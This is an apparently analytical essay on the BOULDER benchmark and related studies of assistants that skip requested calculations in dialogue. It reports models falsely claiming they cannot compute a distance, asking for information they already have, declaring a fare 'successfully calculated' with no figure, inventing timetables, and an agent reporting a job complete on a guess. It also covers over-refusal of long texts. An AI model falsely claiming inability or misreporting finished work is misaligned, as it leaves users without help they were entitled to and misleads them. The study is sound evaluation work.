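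*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives an example in which a model's first answer was wrong but its later reasoning was right. The question was whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this right in all 100 trials with a short prompt that told it to work through the situation and the goal before reaching a result. In one trial with the same instructions inside a commercial interview-coaching product, a Claude model opened with "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be driven there and ended by recommending driving.

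Jo blames the product prompt's instructions to lead with specifics. That is plausible, but the longer prompt also gave the model a role and a word limit, and the study used only one question. The reply is still a clear example of sound reasoning that came too late to change the opening answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines "post-hoc" reasoning as reasoning a model produces after the conclusion is already settled. Reasoning can be post-hoc even when it appears before the answer. To detect this, the study cut the reasoning short at different points and checked whether the model's final answer changed. If it didn't, the omitted steps had probably not affected the answer. An answer written after the working can therefore depend on it, but doesn't necessarily do so.

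*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further. Its researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning, and by altering that activity they could change the answer. When they pushed models towards wrong answers, the written reasoning went wrong in three ways, all of which resemble replies in BOULDER:

- The model starts from false premises that support the answer, as with the half-hourly trains.
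- The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, as with the £1,024 bill.
- Both problems occur together, as with Qwen3 235B's "20 to 30 minutes".

This supports the idea that an early answer can cause the invented data and distorted calculations that follow it. It doesn't prove that this happened in BOULDER, because Kartáč and colleagues looked only at the replies. They suggest only that the models may have invented data to justify their first answer.

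The fixed number can also come from the prompt. In an example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), a shopper buys eight apples at $2 each, and the prompt includes a suggested total of $19. GPT-5.1 correctly worked out $16, then added $3 for an "implicit cost" to reach $19.

### When an approximation is enough

These replies may be defensible because people in conversation often want a rough answer. Someone who asks the distance to a restaurant probably wants to know whether to walk, so "1,284.5 metres" would be an odd answer.

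People round numbers to help their listeners. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) tested this in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* by asking strangers for the time. They estimated that 57% of the students with digital watches rounded to a multiple of five minutes, although reading out the exact time would have been easier. In a second experiment, 94% of people with analogue watches rounded when simply asked the time, but only 49% did when the person asking held up a watch and said it was wrong.

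The people in those experiments read a reasonably accurate time from their watches and adjusted it to suit the listener. "Ten past three" is a helpful answer at 3:08 only if the speaker has looked at a watch. Mistral Small's 1.5 miles is more like an answer from someone who hasn't looked.

A useful estimate would have taken little work. The gallery near La Margherita, for example, is much further south of the restaurant than west of it, so the straight-line distance is only slightly more than the southward distance. An assistant could answer "about 1.3 kilometres" without calculating a square root.

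BOULDER's scoring for distances and train intervals allows for rounding. An answer of "every 20 minutes" scores 0.83 out of 1 when the true average is 19. Kartáč and colleagues also describe the distance task as "calculation or estimation", so overly strict precision requirements can't explain the very low distance scores in dialogue.

The defence of estimates is stronger for prices, where BOULDER requires an exact match, so "around £450" for a £460 hotel bill scores nothing. But the user in those conversations is asking for the total before making a booking and needs a more precise figure than someone asking casually would. An assistant that offers only an estimate should say that it is one.

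Words such as "about" and "roughly" help only if the number is close. *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013) argues that such words explicitly mark a figure as approximate, and finds that readers tend to take round numbers as approximations even without them. A reader of "approximately 1.5 miles" will therefore allow for a small error, but not for a true distance of 600 metres. An assistant that hasn't done the calculation could instead write, "I haven't worked out the distance, but I can if you'd like."

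### Why users may not notice

An answer given in place of the requested computation is harder to notice than an apology because it looks like a result. It often includes a plausible number and a friendly offer to make the booking.

An explanation may make people more likely to rely on a wrong answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared answers from a fictional assistant. When an answer came with an explanation, people relied on it more, whether or not it was correct, and were less likely to ask a follow-up question.

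People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when the explanation was consistent or missing. This finding rests on few examples, since only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. If the same holds for travel questions, some users would catch the £780 bill whose items add up to £840. Qwen3 30B's invented timetable would be much harder to catch because it is consistent with the wrong answer.

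Clickable sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment. A travel assistant could similarly provide a link to the timetable or a map with both places marked, which would let the user check the answer without asking again.

Better models still need such checks. Kartáč and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, the two models with the highest dialogue scores, rarely gave non-answers and that their failures more often came from shortcuts. A user may therefore be less likely to notice when these models fail, even though they fail less often.

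## Replies with no answer, and how they differ from refusal

Kartáč and colleagues found that most of the models in BOULDER sometimes gave non-answers, mainly when a question called for a calculation. These replies can look like refusals or ordinary caution, and sometimes an assistant is right not to answer.

### Three kinds of non-answer

The most common kind of reply with no answer is a capability denial, in which a model writes that it can't do something it can do. When a traveller asked how far the hotel was from the restaurant, Gemini 2.5 Flash apologized and wrote, "I do not have the ability to calculate the distance". Yet it scored 0.98 on distance problems when they were posed in isolation, but only 0.20 in dialogue.

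Gemini sometimes made a tool call before giving up. Some calls went to the real tools, which can search and book but can't measure a distance. Others went to tools that don't exist, such as "get_distance_between_points". That name describes the missing step, so Gemini had apparently identified the right calculation. It could have done that calculation in its reply, but it tried to use a tool instead.

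Command A's apology about the train timetable is also a capability denial, but it concerds access to information rather than skill. It is easier to check than Gemini's claim because a reader can find the timetable in the full conversation. Checking Gemini's claim requires knowing what Gemini can do elsewhere.

In a false clarification, the model asks for information it already has. DeepSeek V3.2 was the most prone to this. In one shortest-path problem, the traveller asked for the best order to walk to several attractions from the hotel. DeepSeek replied that it needed the hotel's address and asked which hotel the traveller was staying at, although in this task's script the assistant has already booked the hotel and the search result gives its position. DeepSeek scored 0.93 on shortest-path problems in isolation and 0.24 in dialogue.

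The system prompt may have encouraged questions of this sort. It included an instruction to ask for more constraints whenever a search returned too many results, so a question was often the right reply earlier in a conversation. But all eight models had this instruction, and only DeepSeek made a habit of asking a question in place of an answer.

The third kind is an empty confirmation. A traveller asked Qwen3 30B for the total fare for a group, and the model replied that the cost had been "successfully calculated and processed" but gave no figure. DeepSeek sometimes did this too. This kind of reply is probably the most misleading of the three, because the model reports the work as finished. A traveller might take "processed" to mean that the tickets are bought.

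Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Mistral Small rarely gave non-answers of any kind. The scores can't show how often the other models gave each kind, because BOULDER's parser returns the same empty value for all three kinds. A false clarification that the traveller could clear up in one message therefore lowers a model's score as much as a flat denial does.

### When it is right not to answer

A policy refusal is often justified, because some requests are wrong to fulfil. If a traveller asked the assistant to book a room with a stolen card number, it would be right to decline, even though it could fill in the form with its booking tool.

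An assistant should also decline to give an answer that the data don't contain. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models know when to answer from a supplied text, includes a passage about a company that bought something "for an undisclosed sum". The question is how much the company paid, and the correct response is a code meaning that the information is missing.

A model should still answer some flawed questions. Another *RefusalBench* problem asks for the chief executive of InnoTech, which the question wrongly describes as a Google subsidiary. The passage names the chief executive, so the correct response is to give the name.

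Questions to the user can also be justified. In one of BOULDER's own scripts, a search finds 59 trains and the assistant asks whether the traveller has a preferred departure time, which only the traveller knows. DeepSeek's question about the hotel has the same form, but the answer was already in the conversation.

Finally, some statements of inability are true. An assistant that can only exchange text can't carry a suitcase to the station, and it should say so.

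### Four questions that separate the cases

These questions, taken in order, are enough to classify most replies:

1. Is the request permitted? If not, declining is a policy refusal.
2. Are the data present, either in the conversation or through a tool the model can call? If not, the assistant should say what is missing, or ask the user if the user is likely to know.
3. Can the same model do the task when it stands alone? If not, "I can't" is true.
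4. Does the reply contain a result derived from the data? If it does, the assistant did the work, though perhaps badly. If it doesn't, the assistant avoided the task.

| Reply | Permitted? | Data present? | Can do it alone? | Result from the data? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini says it can't calculate a distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Capability denial |
| Command A says it has no access to the timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Capability denial |
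| DeepSeek asks which hotel the traveller is staying at | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | False clarification |
| Qwen3 30B says the fare is calculated but gives no figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Empty confirmation |
| An assistant won't use a stolen card | No | – | – | – | Policy refusal |
| An assistant says the text doesn't give the price | Yes | No | – | – | Correct abstention |
| An assistant asks for a preferred departure time | Yes | No, only the user knows | – | – | Justified question |

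A guessed figure is a substituted answer, so it also fails the fourth question. Qwen3 30B may have worked out part of the fare internally, but it gave the traveller no figure, so there is no result to assess.

The third question is the only one that people can't settle by reading the conversation. Kartáč and colleagues could settle it for each problem from the isolated run. A developer without a paired run could use the model's average score for that type of task instead. This works well for Gemini, which scored 0.98 and so can very likely compute any particular distance, but badly for Qwen3 4B on shortest paths, where it scored only 0.61 in isolation. If Qwen3 4B said that it couldn't find the best route, the statement might well be true.

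### "Cannot" and "should not"

A capability denial reads just like a policy refusal, but the two differ in whether the stated reason is true. Both usually include an apology and the word "cannot", and often an offer of other help. Gemini's reply about the hotel included "I cannot fulfill this request", which would be an equally suitable reply to a request for bomb-making instructions.

Researchers have distinguished requests a model cannot fulfil from those it should not. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier classifications mostly covered the second kind. They proposed 16 categories spanning both, and labelled more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets used to train models. In the same year, Brahman and colleagues also looked beyond unsafe requests to ones that are incomplete, that the model doesn't support, that have no determinate answer,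 or that treat the model as a person.

In this scheme "cannot" refusals are responses to instructions that the model is unable to follow, so a false "cannot" has no obvious place. The formal definition has the same gap. von Recum and colleagues define classification as a function

c: (S, I, O) → a set of refusal categories

where S is the system prompt, I is the messages so far and O is the model's reply. These three items are enough to expose Command A's apology, because the timetable is in I. They are not enough for Gemini's, unless whoever does the classifying already knows what Gemini can do. That takes another item, the same model's reply to the isolated problem.

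The newer scheme in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It sorts refusals by whether the reply cites a lack of capacity, a policy, an ethical objection or no reason. A refusal counts as capacity-based if the reply cites a lack of ability, tools or access, whether or not the claim is true. Two people who labelled 100 replies agreed perfectly on these categories, which is less surprising given that they only had to read the stated reason, not check it.

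Li and colleagues sent 16 models 200 prompts, all of them harmful, so their results don't show how often models falsely claim incapacity when someone asks for a train fare. Their rule for judging compliance is still useful here. Before looking at reasons, they judge whether the reply delivers what the user asked for, and they ignore what the model says about its own compliance because it often doesn't match what the reply delivers. By that rule, Qwen3 30B's "successfully calculated" counts as non-compliance, although it contains no apology and no "cannot". Since the model gave no reason, the reply would belong with the refusals that Li and colleagues call "bare".

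Li and colleagues suggest that the reason an assistant gives for not answering may affect whether users change what they are doing, lose trust in the model or just rephrase the request. A traveller who believes that an assistant can't calculate distances will probably open a map and never ask again. If the assistant says instead that the data are missing, the traveller may repeat the search.

An assistant that falsely says it cannot do a task might also be hiding a rule against doing it. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that repeatedly called critical analyses of its own provider "not possible" but readily analysed other companies in the same way. The user suspected a hidden rule against criticizing the provider. If so, the model was refusing on policy grounds and giving a false reason. The evidence is weak, since it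 concerns one model and nobody confirmed that the rule existed. A hidden rule also seems unlikely to explain why an assistant would say it cannot calculate the distance from a hotel to a restaurant.

### Declining to write at length

Models also make doubtful claims of inability when people ask for long texts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, asked 26 models for texts of set lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, for Chinese). Writing a long story is not a computation or a lookup, so this falls outside task avoidance as defined here, but the excuses are much the same. The researchers distinguish two forms:

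- In a direct refusal, the model declines and writes little or nothing of the text. For example, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, apologized and said it wouldn't be able to produce an output that long.
- In a refusal with attempt, the model says that the full length isn't feasible but writes part of the text, or an outline. OpenAI's o1-mini said that 8,192 words exceeded the capacity of a single response, offered to continue in later parts, and began the story.

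A direct refusal contains no answer. A refusal with attempt is more useful because the user gets some of the text and knows that the rest is missing.

Both forms were almost absent for texts of up to 1,024 words. At 4,096 words they made up less than 5% of replies for most models. At 8,192 words they averaged above 10%, and o1-mini and o3-mini declined in nearly half of cases. When o3-mini declined, it mostly refused directly, while o1-mini usually made an attempt.

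The study allows a check, much like BOULDER's, of whether o3-mini could have written the texts, because the researchers gave the models the same writing tasks with differently worded length requirements. The refusal rates come from requests for exactly 8,192 words. When asked for at least 8,192 words, o3-mini fell short by only 12% on average. A direct refusal, which by definition has fewer than 100 words, falls short by about 99%, so direct refusals can't have made up more than about 12% of the replies to the "at least" requests. The model could evidently write at roughly this length most of the time, so its claim that it couldn't was often false.

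Zhang and colleagues detected refusals crudely, by searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "a single response". They then used a limit of 100 words to separate direct refusals from refusals with attempt. A long story in which a character apologizes could therefore count as a refusal with attempt. The same search applied to BOULDER would catch Gemini's apology but miss DeepSeek's question and Qwen3 30B's confirmation.

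The researchers suspect that safety training has taught some models to turn down very long requests, since OpenAI's models declined outright more often than others. Safety training can't be the whole cause, because they also found refusals in a base model, which had not yet had such training. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

One reply in the study, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the more defensible reason that 8,192 characters was far too long for a reasonable summary of the text. This is a judgement about the request rather than a claim of inability, and some users would agree with it.

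### The case for the assistant

The best defence of Gemini is that the developer gave it tools for searching and booking but none for measuring distance, which might reasonably suggest that distances were not part of the assistant's job. Declining is also safer than guessing a wrong distance, as Mistral Small did.

There is some evidence that models infer their abilities from their role. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) reports the reverse mistake, in which models with a service role claimed to take actions they had no means of taking, such as contacting the police. It suggests that they did so because a real facility assistant could make the call. If that is right, a travel role with tools for everything except distances could plausibly lead a model to underestimate its abilities. But this explanation is still a hypothesis, even for the behaviour the study observed.

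The paired result contradicts most of this defence, because Gemini had no distance tool in the isolated setting either and still solved almost every problem. Gemini may have denied having the ability because of what it inferred from its tools, but the denial was still false. It could have given the traveller the correct distance instead of an apology or a guess.

The system prompt did not put such questions out of scope either. Its instructions were to respond with a message or call a tool, and a calculation needs only a message. Fares were even more clearly in scope, because the prompt included the rule that a return ticket costs exactly twice as much as a single, which has no obvious use except in working out prices. Even if the developer had wanted only a booking assistant, the honest reply would have been that distances were outside the model's role, not that it was unable to calculate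 them.

Kartáč and colleagues also ran the dialogues without any tools. Gemini's distance score rose from 0.20 to 0.40, so the tools may have contributed to its denials. It may also have guessed more often, since even a bad guess scores above zero. But the score was still far below 0.98, so the lack of a distance tool can't account for most of the gap.

### Failing to ask when only the user knows

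DeepSeek asked an unnecessary question, but assistants also fail to ask for information they need. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls, on errands across simulated services such as email and calendars. In the multi-turn tasks, the agent needed something that only the user could supply, such as the new time for a family dinner. Its instructions were to search the apps and ask the user for anything they didn't contain.

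Even so, 29.5% of the multi-turn attempts ended without any reply from the user. The researchers reviewed 100 of these attempts to find out whether the agents had asked and got no response. In 99 of them the agent had made no substantive request, and in the other it had asked only about optional edits. The success rate was 50.5% for attempts with a reply and 4.7% for those without one, where most successes came from a default choice that happened to match what the user wanted.

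Agents that didn't ask the user often guessed. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find out how much credit to give a customer. When it ran inside an agent program called OpenHands, it used $100, a figure from another customer's case. In a simpler setup it asked, and the user's answer was $300. The right figure was not in the data, so the agent had no calculation to avoid and should have asked. The $100 therefore differs from a substituted answer at the second of the four questions, although it looks like one.

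Other agents kept searching. In one setup, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls looking for information that only the user had, though it asked the user in the simpler setup.

Models varied widely in how often they got a reply from the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash got one in 47.7% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 96.2%. A reply doesn't guarantee that the agent asked the right question. In a sample of 30 attempts by Claude Fable 5 that got a reply, only 22 of its opening messages requested the missing information. In one of the other eight, it reported the job as complete based on a guess.

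These figures probably overstate how often agents fail to ask in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues designed tasks in which asking was the hard part. Even so, they show the risk of fixing DeepSeek's habit by training it to ask less. A model trained simply to ask fewer questions would stop bothering the traveller about the hotel, but it would also be more likely to invent a time for the family dinner. Training a model simply to ask more would have the opposite effect.

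The model needs to learn when a question is necessary, and asking fewer needless questions doesn't have to mean missing more necessary ones. In *MultiVerse*, GPT-6 Astra consulted users more than any other model, and it also had the lowest rate of breaking instructions about when to ask and when to proceed without asking, at 1.1%. Neither figure directly counts needless questions. A developer could test for them by running the same conversation with and without the hotel's name and checking that the model asks for it only when it is missing.

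## Which features of a dialogue bring avoidance on

The dialogue version of a BOULDER problem adds a travel role, seven tool descriptions and a few earlier turns to the isolated version, and its question is more casual. Any of these differences could be why a model stops doing the calculation. To find out which ones matter, Kartáč and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one feature and keep the rest the same as far as possible.

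Two of the ablations add part of the dialogue to the isolated prompt, and three others remove something from the dialogue. The averages below are approximate means over all eight models and eight tasks.

| Version | What changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Nothing | 0.90 |
| Role added | The isolated prompt gains two sentences, one about being a travel guide for Cambridge and one about a friendly, polite tone | 0.87 |
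| Merged dialogue | One user message contains all the traveller's requests, and the tools are gone | 0.74 |
| Turns added | The isolated prompt gains the earlier user and assistant messages, without the tool calls | 0.72 |
| No tools | The dialogue loses its tool descriptions and tool calls, and the data moves to the system prompt | 0.63 |
| Fewer domains | The dialogue loses the areas of work that the task doesn't need, along with their tools | 0.60 |
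| Full dialogue | Nothing | 0.54 |

No single change accounts for the full 0.36 gap in score between the isolated prompt and the dialogue. Adding turns to the isolated prompt lowers its score by 0.18, half of the gap. Merging the dialogue and removing its tools raises the dialogue's score by 0.20, which is still 0.16 below the isolated score.

### A collapse that takes several features

Qwen3 4B's distance score falls from 1.00 in isolation to 0.03 in the full dialogue. The score stays at 1.00 when only the role is added to the isolated prompt, and is 0.99 when only the earlier turns are added. Neither addition alone reproduces the drop, but these two tests don't rule out that the role and the earlier turns contribute to it together.

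The results differ when the researchers start from the dialogue and simplify it. The score rises to 0.53 with fewer domains, to 0.36 without tools, and to 0.99 when they merge the conversation into one message.

The 0.99 corresponds to an error of about five metres under BOULDER's formula, so the model must have calculated nearly every distance. The middle scores are ambiguous. An average of 0.36, for example, could mean that about a third of the replies had the right distance and the rest had none, or that most replies contained a guess that was off by almost a kilometre. Removing the tools may therefore have replaced some apologies with guesses without getting the model to calculate many more distances.

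Four of these results fit into a grid, according to whether the dialogue has the travel assistant's system prompt and whether it has earlier turns. The merged version keeps most of the system prompt but has no earlier turns, and the no-tools version has both.

| Qwen3 4B, distance | No earlier turns | Earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Travel-assistant prompt without tools | 0.99 | 0.36 |

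The travel prompt and the earlier turns each lower the score by only 0.01 on their own. If their effects added up, the score with both would be 0.98, but it is 0.36. Putting the tools back removes most of the remaining score.

The averages over all models and tasks don't show this pattern. On average, the turns lower the score by 0.18 and the travel prompt lowers it by 0.16. If these effects simply added, the score with both would be 0.56, but it is 0.63. The two effects overlap a little, possibly because both versions also change how the question is put to the model.

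### Cases where one feature is enough

Other models lose much of their distance score to a single change.

| Distance task | Qwen3 4B | Mistral Small | Command A | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Role added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turns added | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Merged dialogue | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| No tools | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
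| Fewer domains | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Full dialogue | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Adding the earlier turns lowers Mistral Small's score from 1.00 to 0.43, close to its full-dialogue score of 0.36. But the split into multiple turns doesn't clearly explain the drop, because merging the conversation into one message raises the score only to 0.47, about what the model scores without tools or with fewer domains.

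Mistral Small's direction scores follow the same pattern. They are 0.99 in isolation and 0.88 with the role added, but between 0.47 and 0.54 in every other version. The number of turns can't explain this, because the merged version has only one user message. In all the low-scoring versions, the data and the question are in separate messages and the question is the traveller's own, while in the two high-scoring versions the data and the question are in one message. For this model, that difference seems to matter more than the conversation does.

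On departure times, the role alone, two sentences about being a friendly travel guide, lowers Qwen3 4B's score from 0.95 to 0.29, close to its 0.18 in the full dialogue. Most of the other models barely change. The merged version contains the same two sentences, yet Qwen3 4B scores 0.86 on it, so the role's effect on this model depends on the rest of the prompt.

On ticket prices, Command A scores 0.88 in isolation and 0.36 in the full dialogue. Removing the tools but keeping the role and the earlier turns brings the score back to 0.86, so the tools account for almost all of the drop.

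### Are multiple turns the main cause?

Kartáč and colleagues conclude that having multiple turns contributes most to avoidance, and that the role and the tools have smaller effects. They cite two comparisons, both flawed, in which adding turns lowers the scores and merging the dialogue into one message raises them.

The merged version also removes the tools, so comparing it with the full dialogue gives the turns credit for both changes. The fairer comparison is with the no-tools version:

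- Removing the tools raises the average from 0.54 to 0.63, a gain of 0.09.
- Merging the turns as well raises it from 0.63 to 0.74, a further gain of 0.11.

On these figures, the turns matter only slightly more than the tools, but their effect is more consistent across models. Merging the turns raises every model's average by between 0.06 and 0.21. Removing the tools raises Command A's average by 0.25, but the averages of Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise by 0.02 or less.

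The shortest-path task may make merging look less useful than it is. All eight models score between 0.28 and 0.38 on the merged version, and Claude scores 0.33, down from 0.67 in the full dialogue. Such different models are unlikely to find a simpler prompt equally hard, so the merged question for this task may be flawed. Without this task, merging raises scores by about 0.13.

The no-tools version is also an imperfect comparison. It moves the search results into the system prompt, and the printed example describes only the train task in detail, while the full dialogue describes all four tasks. Part of the improvement from removing tools may therefore come from the narrower prompt.

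The version with added turns has no tools that could confound the comparison, but it also moves the data from the user's message to the system prompt and replaces the specific instruction with a general one to "answer the user's questions". The traveller asks the question at the end, in their own words.

The train-frequency task suggests that this can matter a lot. In the printed example, only the isolated prompt and the version with the role added tell the model to "calculate". The averages over the eight models fall into two groups:

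| Version | Train-frequency score | Data and an instruction to calculate in one message? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.85 | Yes |
| Role added | 0.85 | Yes |
| Merged dialogue | 0.65 | No |
| Fewer domains | 0.64 | No |
| Turns added | 0.64 | No |
| Full dialogue | 0.64 | No |
| No tools | 0.61 | No |

Once the instruction and the data are separated, the presence of earlier turns, tools or extra domains makes hardly any difference. The whole loss on this task could come from the wording or from the position of the data. Deleting only the word "calculate" from the isolated prompt would settle which.

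In the distance task, by contrast, the average falls to 0.73 with turns added, to 0.47 without tools and to 0.22 in the full dialogue, so the conversation and the tools clearly lower it beyond any effect of wording. Avoidance is also easiest to recognize in this task, so the researchers' conclusion probably holds better for avoidance than for the dialogue gap as a whole. Still, the claim that the gap is "largely driven" by multiple turns is stronger than the ablations support. The turns probably account for between a third and a half of the gap, and the upper figure includes any effect of the new wording.

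### Results that run the other way

Some versions that should be easier than the full dialogue are harder. With turns added to the isolated prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.25 on opening hours, compared with 1.00 in isolation and 0.93 in the full dialogue, which includes the same turns and much more. The other seven models score between 0.75 and 1.00 with turns added. This result alone pulls Claude's average for that version below its full-dialogue average.

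Other reversals are less extreme:

- Removing the tools lowers Claude's direction score from 0.95 to 0.67.
- Removing unneeded domains lowers Qwen3 30B's departure-time score from 0.88 to 0.45.
- Gemini scores 0.98 on departure times in the full dialogue but 0.73 without tools and 0.64 with turns added to the isolated prompt.

These differences are well beyond the margin of error for a single score, so they are more likely to be reactions to particular prompts than chance. A model may treat a list of restaurants in a system prompt differently from the same list in a search result. The study does not explain the differences. An average over many models and tasks is safer evidence than any one of these scores. A developer who wants to know whether removing tools would help a particular assistant has to test that assistant.

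### Shorter replies, less working

The ablations show which changes matter but not why. One explanation is that models write shorter replies in conversation, even without a length limit, and so leave out the intermediate steps. Kartáč and colleagues found that adding only the role to the isolated prompt also seemed to shorten replies considerably. An instruction in the dialogue prompt to take more time when needed did not make replies longer.

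This fits the models' tendency to answer first, but it doesn't prove that brevity causes avoidance. An apology is short because it contains no calculation, so a model that avoids more tasks for some other reason will also write shorter replies on average. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the lengths of only those replies that attempt the problem, or force a model to write at length in the dialogue and see whether it then does the calculation.

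The role ablation is some evidence against a simple version of the explanation. The role shortened replies but lowered the average score by only 0.03, and every model still scored at least 0.98 on distances. A model can evidently shorten a reply a lot and still keep the calculation, since a distance and its working fit in one sentence.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that brevity can even help. Four large models answered questions either freely or under a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. Their accuracy was 26 percentage points higher under the limit. However, Hakim used only 115 problems, selected from 1,485 because large models did worse on them than small ones. Almost any change of prompt might help on questions chosen because the original prompt led to wrong answers, so the result doesn't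 show that brevity helps in general.

A third prompt in the same experiment asked for only the final answer. It shortened the large models' median reply only slightly, from 78 tokens to 57, but accuracy fell for both large and small models. Losing the last few words of reasoning seems to hurt accuracy more than losing the padding around them.

Shorter reasoning can also go with better results when the task isn't a calculation, so it isn't by itself a sign of failure. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested a method that cut models' reasoning per decision by 42% to 81.5% in conversations with social goals. With one model, donations in a persuasion task rose from 0.68 to 0.76 on the study's scale.

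### What earlier turns do to reasoning

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested the effect of context more directly in *Reasoning Shift*. They gave models difficult problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or as the second question in a conversation that began with an unrelated problem. Unlike the models in BOULDER, most of these models had a separate reasoning stage before the visible answer.

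The reasoning usually became much shorter. On graduate-level science questions, one earlier exchange had these effects:

| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, second turn | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12,927 | 3,334 | 89.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12,364 | 4,722 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11,121 | 4,669 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
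| gpt-oss-120b | 10,762 | 4,476 | 78.3% | 72.5% |

Gemini cut its reasoning by 74% and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, so much of the reasoning it dropped was unnecessary for these questions. Kimi and gpt-oss lost more accuracy.

The first exchange was unrelated to the second question and contained no travel role, tools or friendly tone. This makes it more plausible that earlier turns alone can reduce how much work a model does, as BOULDER suggests.

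Rodionov and colleagues also tested whether the context itself made the model stop reasoning sooner. They took reasoning that Qwen3.5-27B had produced for isolated problems, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model regenerate them after different amounts of earlier conversation. With no earlier conversation, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 12% of the time. This rose to 19% after one unrelated exchange and 29% after four. The reasoning before the cut was identical in each case, so only the earlier conversation could have caused the difference.

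These models mostly cut checking, though. In another test, with Qwen3 32B, one prior exchange made the first candidate answer appear only 5.5% earlier, but shortened the reasoning after that answer by about 21%. The models still did the calculation, whereas a model that apologizes for having no timetable, or says 1.5 miles without looking at the map, has skipped it.

The evidence is thinner for models used without a reasoning stage, as BOULDER's were. Qwen3.5-27B's replies were 19% shorter after the Shakespeare with its reasoning stage off, compared with 53% shorter with it on. Olmo-3 7B Instruct, a small model without such a stage, wrote longer replies to mathematics problems after an earlier exchange (1,089 tokens, up from 925), and its accuracy fell slightly, from 91.2% to 90.5%. Kimi K2 also reasoned for slightly longer in the second turn on olympiad problems.

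Restoring the length of the reasoning may not restore its accuracy, either. The researchers trained a small Olmo reasoning model on examples with irrelevant text in front of them. When problems followed a very long unrelated conversation, this training lengthened the model's reasoning from 1,611 tokens to 2,606, close to its normal length, but raised its accuracy only from 89.1% to 89.8%. The same trained model scored 96.1% on isolated problems. The context seems to make reasoning less effective as well as shorter.

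### Leaving the work to the tools

Another explanation is that a list of tools leads a model to treat anything the tools can't do as outside its task. Gemini's denials in BOULDER and its calls to a nonexistent distance tool fit this explanation well.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions that need no tool, such as what the capital of Australia is. The models answered with and without access to a related tool that couldn't supply the answer. Across the models, correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

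Unnecessary tool calls explain only part of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% but called the tool in just 7.8% of cases. Asked which instrument measures wind speed, it correctly answered "anemometer" when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

Most of the questions test knowledge, but one group resembles BOULDER's problems. In this group, the tool computes definite integrals, but the user asks for an indefinite one, such as the integral of x², which takes a line of school calculus. The median model got only 37% of these right, one of the two lowest figures among the ten subjects. Paturi and colleagues note that the largest losses came where the tool's function was closest to the question, as if the tool's scope limited what the models could answer. BOULDER's travel assistant is in a similar position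 because it has no distance tool.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool present, and GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also in BOULDER, fell from 99.6% to 59.4%.

BOULDER's scripts include earlier searches, which could themselves make performance worse, but in this experiment an earlier tool call had no consistent effect. Of the 1,056 answers that became wrong when the tool was added, 410 became correct again with an earlier call, but 232 answers that had stayed correct became wrong. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 38.0% to 65.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59.4% to 56.0%.

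The BOULDER ablations partly support this explanation. Without tools, Gemini's ticket-price score rises from 0.32 to 0.87, a much larger gain than on distances, as expected if the tools had led it to treat the calculation as outside its role. But its direction score falls from 0.99 to 0.73, which the explanation doesn't predict.

Tools can also displace reasoning when they work. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studied models that could run code. The tool raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models substituted its output for reasoning, and their explanations became less coherent the more they used it. Unlike the models in BOULDER, these models had a tool that did the calculation.

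### Clutter, or a second job

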